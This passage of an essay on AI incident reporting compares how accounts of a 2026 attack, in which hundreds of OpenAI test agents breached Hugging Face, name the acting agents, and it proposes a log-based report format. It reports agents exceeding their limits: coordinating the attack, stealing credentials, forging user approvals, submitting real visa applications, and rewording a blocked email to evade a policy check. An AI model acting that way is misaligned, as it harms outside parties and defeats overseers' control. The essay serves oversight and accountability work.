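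They also think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the models' errors. The two views are compatible and suggest using people for the parts that matter most. GPT-5.6 Sol identified 11 agents as the main coordinators of the attack. At 50 hours per agent, one person could read all their transcripts in about 14 weeks, and a small team could finish in less than a month. The team would still depend on the model having picked the right agents.

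### Three events in five accounts

The published accounts differ in how precisely they identify the agents. Three events allow a fair comparison because each was a turning point in the attack, and the times that Wijk and colleagues and OpenAI give for each are no more than ten minutes apart. The table shows whom each account presents as acting in the sentence that reports the event. It includes the main text of OpenAI's technical report, the list of key events at the end of that report, and the timeline in a shorter post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

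| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI, main text | OpenAI, list of events | OpenAI, shorter post | Hugging Face, July 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of Hugging Face credentials, July 10 | 38148c | "an internal-only research agent" | nobody | "an agent" | event not described |
| Upload of a dataset that exposes private data, early on July 11 | 38148c | "an internal-only research agent" | nobody | "agents" | event not described |
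| First command run on Hugging Face's servers, afternoon of July 11 | JAN183411 | "an agent" | nobody | "agents" | "a malicious dataset" |

The list of events is the least informative about who did what. Its entry for the second event, "HDF5 dataset file uploaded to Hugging Face repository", doesn't name the uploader. In the next entry, three minutes later, the subject is one of Hugging Face's servers, which "opens crafted dataset file and returns internal config". Anyone who reads the whole list will understand that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and the entry about the credentials includes a second sentence with "agents" as its subject. But people often copy single entries from a timeline, and someone who saw only the one about the server could think that Hugging Face had leaked its own data by accident.

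The main text of OpenAI's report always attributes these events to an actor, but "an internal-only research agent" could be any of hundreds. Readers can learn only from the names in Wijk and colleagues' account that the same agent found the credentials and built the dataset. An engineer investigating why the attack succeeded would learn from those names that a single transcript covers two of the three turning points.

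OpenAI's description has an advantage too, because it identifies the model. Wijk and colleagues do not say which model 38148c ran on, so readers need both reports to learn that it was an instance of the internal research model.

Elsewhere, OpenAI uses the word "workload", as in "A separate evaluation workload later reused that credential". A workload is a computing job, and this one presumably contained an agent. Like "svc-ops" in the invented log, the word names the technical setting instead of the agent. Wijk and colleagues are not perfectly consistent either, and sometimes make the message board the actor, as when they write that "the board" extracted information about the scoring system.

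A summary that names the right agent can still leave out others that contributed. According to Wijk and colleagues, PHASEONE10841 started the search for Hugging Face credentials by asking about them on the board, and MARB051 probably gave 38148c the task. The investigators inferred MARB051's role from 38148c's reasoning, in which it mentioned needing to report to "MARB", and could not check this after leaving OpenAI. So "38148c found the credentials" is correct, but a fuller account would mention the other two agents and mark MARB051's role as uncertain.

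These three events were chosen deliberately, so they show that accounts differ but not how often accounts omit an actor. The texts also had different purposes. Hugging Face wrote its disclosure within days, before it knew about OpenAI's part. The comparison does not measure how AI models write, because the companies do not say whether a model drafted these sentences.

### One attacker or seven hundred

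The accounts disagree on the number of attackers. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published after OpenAI had come forward, describes the attacker in the singular, as "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models", and attributes about 17,600 recovered actions to it. OpenAI's investigators counted about 700 agents.

The difference probably comes from the evidence each side had. Hugging Face saw a stream of commands from short-lived environments, many of which used the same stolen credentials and tools. That stream did not necessarily show where one agent stopped and another began. OpenAI had a separate transcript for each agent.

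The figure of 700 comes from a search in which GPT-5.6 Sol looked for agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly meant to help the attack, such as looking for exposed credentials. Some may have taken part only briefly. "About 700 agents took part in the attack" is therefore a better summary than "about 700 agents broke into Hugging Face".

OpenAI mostly writes about "agents" in its report, but in one sentence it credits "an instance of this model" with the main chain of actions that compromised Hugging Face. This is hard to reconcile with the account by Wijk and colleagues, who attribute the first stolen files to 38148c and the first command on the servers to JAN183411. It may just be loose wording, since elsewhere in the report OpenAI describes several agents building on one another's work.

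The number of agents involved affects what OpenAI needs to fix. If a single agent had carried out the attack, OpenAI could concentrate on why that agent misbehaved. Because hundreds took part, it also has to explain why so many joined in and how they were able to communicate.

### The people in the accounts

In its shorter post, OpenAI describes the attack as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". This is consistent with the accounts, in which no one told the agents to attack Hugging Face and their instructions limited them to the assigned weakness in the test program. But people decided to run the test with reduced safeguards and to restart it after earlier trouble, so both they and the agents contributed to the incident.

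OpenAI's wording about its own decisions varies. In its technical report, it describes the decision to restart testing as "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7", without mentioning that anyone made it. In the shorter post, it uses a similar phrase at one point but later writes "we restarted cybersecurity evaluations". Wijk and colleagues describe the same decision by writing that OpenAI "gave approval to restart experiments".

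The technical report describes what some employees knew. In late May, "an internal team" saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet. On June 27, staff responding to an alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a more serious incident on July 5 were unaware of the board or its significance.

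Some OpenAI employees knew about the message board, but the leaders responsible for the response apparently did not, so it would be misleading to say either that OpenAI knew or that it didn't. Treating the company as a single actor hides the failure to pass on the information, which may be the most useful lesson from this part of the story. A report can make the distinction by referring to roles instead of naming individuals, as OpenAI's does.

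OpenAI's shorter post omits some of this detail. Its passage about the same period mentions the team that saw the board in May and the leaders who were unaware of it in July, but leaves out the staff who advised against stopping the run in June. Those staff are the only people in the sequence who are known to have considered stopping the agents and decided against it.

News reports stated OpenAI's responsibility more directly than its own technical report did. The technical report acknowledges that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", which makes the signals the subject and does not say who should have responded. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". This names OpenAI, but "missed" does not fit the events of June 27, when staff noticed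 the activity, investigated it and let the run continue.

The outside investigators could not determine who at OpenAI should have acted. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. Their report gives June 26 as the formal starting date, but nearly all of their transcripts date from July 7 or later. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of the company's own investigation. As a result, almost every actor in their 91-page report is an AI agent. The failure attribution benchmarks have the same limitation, but here it came from the questions OpenAI and the investigators agreed on before anyone opened a transcript.

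## What an oversight report should record about the actor

The published accounts of the Hugging Face attack differ in how precisely they identify the agents. The laws on reporting such incidents would not have resolved this difference. They set out who must report, how soon and to whom, but rarely specify which actors a report must name.

### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to requiring a record of who acted. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically. For systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance, the log must also identify the people who verified each result. The article has no similar requirement for other high-risk systems, so a hiring system's log could probably comply without showing who acted on its advice.

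Since August 2025, the Act has also required the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes a draft code of practice for these companies, which calls for "the chain of events" behind an incident and an analysis of its root cause. But a report can describe a chain of events without naming any actor. For example, "HDF5 dataset file uploaded to Hugging Face repository", from OpenAI's list of key events, would be an acceptable entry even though it omits who uploaded the file.

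California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Its reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline, and the version the legislature passed in 2025 requires all of these items except internal use. Neither list has a field for the agent that acted, whoever instructed it, or the account it used.

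Many incidents never reach these forms. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had argued in July that the attack showed the need for better rules on sharing information.

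In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent does something significant without instruction and breaches limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so if an agent obeys an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page, the action counts as instructed.

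An investigator therefore can't apply the definition without knowing who instructed the agent. In the invented log, the planning agent told the cleanup agent to delete the orders database, but the planning agent is neither the operator nor an attacker. Dana had asked only for unused databases to be removed. Whether the deletion was uninstructed depends on whether her request covered it, and an investigator who reads only "the orders database was deleted" can't decide that.

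The NSA's announcement of the guidance describes control incidents as actions outside "the user's intent" (NSA, 2026), while the guidance itself refers to the operator's instructions and controls. Dana is the user and her company is the operator. If she had asked for a deletion that company policy forbade, the agent would have followed her intent but breached the company's limits by carrying it out.

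The guidance also calls for companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs and write after-action reports, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance also calls for more executive involvement in decisions to pause or restart a project. A company that follows this advice should also record who made the decision, which OpenAI's statement "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7" leaves out.

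The responsibilities of developers, deployers and users are still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the findings of a meeting of more than 400 people, lists clarifying them as future work.

### Which records to keep, and who may see them

Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence between the incident report and the records a company keeps for investigators. The report would include the exact model and version, the tools available to the agent, and the parts of its log that do not expose private information. The company would keep all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers for the user, session and component. Investigators could ask for these records and, in serious cases, access to the system.

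This is a sensible way to protect users, but it leaves whose login the agent used out of the proposed report. The report records whether a tool requires a login, while the company keeps the record of whose login it was. In the example of the agent that opened a pull request with Priya's token, readers would learn that the tool needed a token but not that the agent had used hers. A report could disclose that the agent used another employee's credentials without publishing the credentials or her name.

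Public accounts can leave out other causes too. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The summary "Copilot disclosed the data" would name the right AI system but omit the attacker. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot would have mistaken the instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Investigators would need the log to find out, and even Copilot's written reasoning might not reflect how it reached its decision.

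Records also have to last long enough to be available when a problem is discovered. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its rules. Some Anthropic and OpenAI customers had agreements that the companies would store nothing by default. Thirty days can be too short, as with a false tip that Hoefer describes, which an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and the company detected only in late September. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an agent handles money or uses people's accounts, even if nobody has reported a problem.

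Nian and colleagues start from the verdict that an auditor has to reach, which they write as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is whether the action complied with a given policy, r is the responsible component or chain of responsibility, and σ is the record's protection against tampering. The chain might run from a user through an agent and an add-on to an outside service, and include a person's approval, so an auditor who knows only which agent ran the command knows only the end of the chain.

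A policy check can also be undecidable. Suppose Dana's company requires the owner of a database to approve its deletion, but the logging software has no field for approvals. Then the log can't show whether the agents broke the rule. Missing context causes a similar problem. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. If the log shows only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell an ordinary message from a second attempt to get around the rules, or see that a person approved it.

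Better logging doesn't have to slow agents much. Nian and colleagues tested a program, Aegis, that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed record. Each record depends on the one before it, so altering an entry breaks the chain. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per call, or roughly 8 seconds for a run with a thousand calls. But Aegis records the agent that made the call more reliably than the agents and people who led it to do so. And if a signed entry shows only svc-ops, it is good evidence that one of the two agents acted but doesn't show which one. The researchers built Aegis themselves and have not yet shown a complete audit of a working system.

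GovAI's brief recommends that lawmakers require "more reliable agent attribution" and specify which data developers must preserve. Better attribution would have helped Hugging Face, which for several days did not know whose agents had attacked it. The brief also recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of the most serious ones.

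Independence matters here because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, public incident databases depend on news reports and voluntary submissions, while developers have complete logs but little incentive to share unflattering findings. Regulators can demand the logs but may lack the expertise to interpret them. Outside investigators could supply that expertise, though Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. An investigation's terms matter as much as who conducts it, as the narrow scope of the Hugging Face investigation showed.

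### Naming the actor without blaming a culprit

Some investigators avoid assigning blame. After an outage, many software companies hold a blameless review, in which engineers explain what they did and what they knew at the time without fear of punishment. The international rules for investigating air accidents, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, state that the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The reasoning in both fields is that people who expect punishment hide their mistakes, so nobody can fix the conditions that led to them.

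AI companies have the same problem. Hoefer points out that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. That information would be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The OpenAI staff who advised in June that there was no need to stop the test might have been less forthcoming if they had expected a public report to name them.

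A report can still identify the actor by role instead of name. Air accident reports routinely describe what the captain and the first officer did, because the accident would make no sense otherwise. A software review can likewise record that "the on-call engineer restarted the server," which prompts readers to ask what the engineer could see at the time. "The server was restarted" doesn't prompt that question or even show whether a person was involved.

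The objection to naming actors is stronger when it concerns wording. Readers blamed Mrs Smith more for the restaurant fire when she was the subject of the verbs. A report that begins every sentence with "the on-call engineer" may likewise lead readers to blame the engineer more than its author intended. Using a role instead of a name also does little to hide someone in a small team, where everyone knows who was on call. It would help to state each person's action once, along with their instructions and what they knew, and to keep names in a restricted version. This would probably reduce the harm but not eliminate it, and staff will speak freely only if the company really doesn't punish them.

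Blameless questioning is useful with AI agents for a different reason. Some of the models that Mao and colleagues tested often accepted false accusations. An investigator who asks the cleanup agent why it lost the company's data may get an apology with little information about what happened. A better question is "Which databases did you delete, and on whose instruction?" The investigator can check the answer against the log.

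When liability is a concern, it makes more sense to restrict how others may use a report than to let its author leave out who acted. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although the underlying facts can still reach the court in other ways. GovAI proposes testing a safe harbour for AI companies, which would give them some legal protection in return for early and candid reporting. If the protection were too broad, a company could admit negligence and face no consequences.

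### A format for the report

The format below is a proposal that draws on the evidence in earlier sections, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Each action that matters gets its own row. Here is how it would look for the invented database log:

| Actor | Action | Authority | Account | Log lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Asked the planning agent to free storage by removing databases that nobody uses | Unknown (the log does not show what Dana may approve) | dana | 1 |
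| Planning agent | Listed the databases and found no reads of "orders" for 90 days | Dana's request, line 1 | svc-ops | 2 |
| Planning agent | Told the cleanup agent that "orders" was unused and to delete it | Dana's request, line 1, which covered only unused databases | None | 3 |
| Cleanup agent | Opened the description of "orders", which reads "Needed for the yearly audit" | Planning agent's instruction, line 3 | svc-ops | 4 |
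| Cleanup agent | Deleted "orders" | Planning agent's instruction, line 3 | svc-ops | 5, 6 |
| Unknown | Gave svc-ops permission to delete databases | Unknown | Unknown | None |

A separate conclusion could read: "The planning agent probably concluded that nobody needed the database because it had gone 90 days without reads. The log does not show why the cleanup agent went ahead after opening the description."

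The actor column should identify each party precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones. "An internal-only research agent" is too vague if hundreds of agents fit the description. The entry for an AI agent needs a unique identifier and the model's name and version. A public report can use pseudonyms if they are consistent, as Wijk and colleagues did with "PHASEONE[big]". The experiment on police killings supports naming the actor only indirectly, because its readers were not reviewers with access to a log.

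The report should describe each action with a plain verb and an object, such as "deleted the orders database" rather than "retired a legacy resource". The studies in which euphemisms made wrongdoing seem less serious indirectly support this. The Hugging Face attack, in which a malicious change was labelled "isolated diagnostics", also suggests that plain wording matters.

Authority means whose instruction or approval the actor was following, and it is easily confused with permission. Svc-ops had permission to delete any database, but Dana had authorised the removal of unused ones only. The field should cite the line containing the instruction, because an agent may claim an approval that nobody gave. Real cases suggest that this field is needed. Users of coding agents have reported that an agent wrote an approval itself and attributed it to them. Hoefer describes another case, in which an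 Anthropic model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form but found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The summary "The model submitted visa applications during a test" would name the right actor but wrongly imply that the test called for the submissions.

The table lists the account in its own column so that nobody mistakes it for the actor. The case for this comes from examples of shared and borrowed logins, and no experiment has tested whether a separate column prevents the mistake. Here, the column shows that both agents used svc-ops, so revoking that account's permissions will restrict them both.

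Log references let a reader check the rest of the row. The best argument for including them is the Hugging Face attack, whose investigators kept a quotation from an agent's reasoning but lost track of which agent had written it. The report should also state what each cited line proves. Line 5 shows that the cleanup agent ran the command. Line 6 shows that the deletion succeeded but identifies only svc-ops, so citing it alone would leave the name in the actor column without evidence.

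Keeping conclusions out of the table has the strongest experimental support, although the evidence comes from auditor models rather than people. Wrong suspicions misled Arslan's auditor models, but correct ones sometimes helped. A company should therefore store suspicions separately, as Arslan suggests, and decide who sees them and when.

Observations and conclusions can be hard to separate when an actor did nothing. A report may observe that the log contains no warning from the cleanup agent about the audit, but the conclusion that the agent warned nobody follows only if the log captures every message the agent could send. Nian and colleagues describe the same difficulty with whole phases of a run, because a missing phase may not have happened or may have gone unrecorded. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase could help.

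"Unknown" is an acceptable entry in any field. Microsoft warns in its guidance on responding to AI incidents that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without finding a single defect, and that privacy settings can limit the available records. Forcing an answer encourages guessing, but there is no good evidence that offering "unknown" as an option is enough. Arslan's agents could leave the suspected origin blank and hardly ever did. It might work better to require the author to cite a line for every name and write "unknown" if no line supports one.

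If the actor is unknown, the entry should also say why. The log may have no field for the actor, the company may have deleted the log, or a search may have found nothing, and each calls for a different response. In the last case, someone may only need to search again, as OpenAI's repeated search for the writers of the Hugging Face messages showed.

Finally, the report should name the model that wrote it and include the instructions it received. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for tests of agents, where the log should contain the grader's inputs, rubric and decision as well as the agent's work. Arslan's results give a reason to do the same in oversight reports, since a prompt that asserted a defect often led the auditor to accept one in clean runs. A reader who can see that the model was told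 to "find the agent that caused the data loss" has reason to doubt that any agent caused it.

### Checking the report against the log

A reader with little time should first look for sentences that don't name an actor, since these can be spotted without opening the log. These include sentences whose subject is an account, a tool or an event, such as "svc-ops deleted the database" or "a deletion occurred". If a nearby sentence names the actor, there may be nothing wrong. Otherwise, the reader should look up the action in the log to find out who performed it.

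This will find erasures but not misattributions or fabrications, because a sentence with the wrong name looks complete. To find those, the reader has to trace some of the complete sentences too. For "the cleanup agent deleted the orders database", the reader would compare the actor and action with line 5, then check the instruction in line 3 and the confirmation in line 6. The reader should do this before looking at the report's conclusion. Nobody has tested whether a written suspicion misleads human reviewers as it misled Arslan's auditors, but reading in this order takes no extra time.

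A random sample is a poor way to find a single serious error. Suppose a report has 40 claims and one is wrong. A reader who checks 10 at random has a 25% chance of finding it. If four are wrong, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 70%. It is therefore better to trace every claim about an action that is hard to undo or affects outsiders, such as a deletion, a payment or a message to another company, and sample the rest.

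Random samples are more useful for judging the model that writes the reports. If a company checks 60 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 5%. The claims should come from many different reports because errors within one report are often related.

Tracing claims from the report to the log can't reveal an action that the report omits, so the reader also has to work from the log to the report. Kirgis and colleagues use database deletion as an example. Deletions are rare, so a person can easily dismiss the false alarms, and the search should miss as few real deletions as possible. An ordinary program could list every command in the log that might delete something, and the reader could then look for each one in the report. Where another system, such as the database server or an email gateway, keeps its own record, comparing that record with the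 agent's log may reveal actions missing from the log.

Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that AI companies now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for researchers to read. According to Johnson, the federal guidance warns against relying on AI systems alone.

References make it practical for people to check some of a report's claims. Suppose a company produces 1,000 reports a day with 40 claims each, and tracing a claim takes three minutes. Checking every claim would take 2,000 hours a day, the work of 250 people. Checking only the five most serious claims in each report would take 250 hours, or about 31 people. At 50 reports a day, two people could do it. Tracing may take longer than three minutes when an instruction appears thousands of lines before the action, but it is still much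 faster than reading whole logs.

A second model could trace the remaining claims, with people checking a sample of its work. It should receive the log lines and the table, but not the first model's conclusion. Relying on its judgment alone for serious claims would be risky, since the models that Ramnath and colleagues tested were only moderately good at detecting swapped speakers.

Storage costs money too, and companies can't keep every detail forever. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* describes the US cybersecurity agency's useful rule of tying each decision about what to log, and for how long, to a question investigators will need to answer. For the deleted database, they would need to know which agent ran the command, who instructed it, whose account it used and what it had read beforehand. Those fields take up little space compared with the full text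 of everything the agents read, so a company could keep them for years after deleting the rest. It should also keep the cited passages, because readers can't check a reference to line 4 if that line has been deleted.

The 50 reports that reviewers check each day should include some chosen at random from runs that no monitor flagged. If reviewers check only flagged runs, they will miss those in which a monitor misclassified a harmful action as routine.
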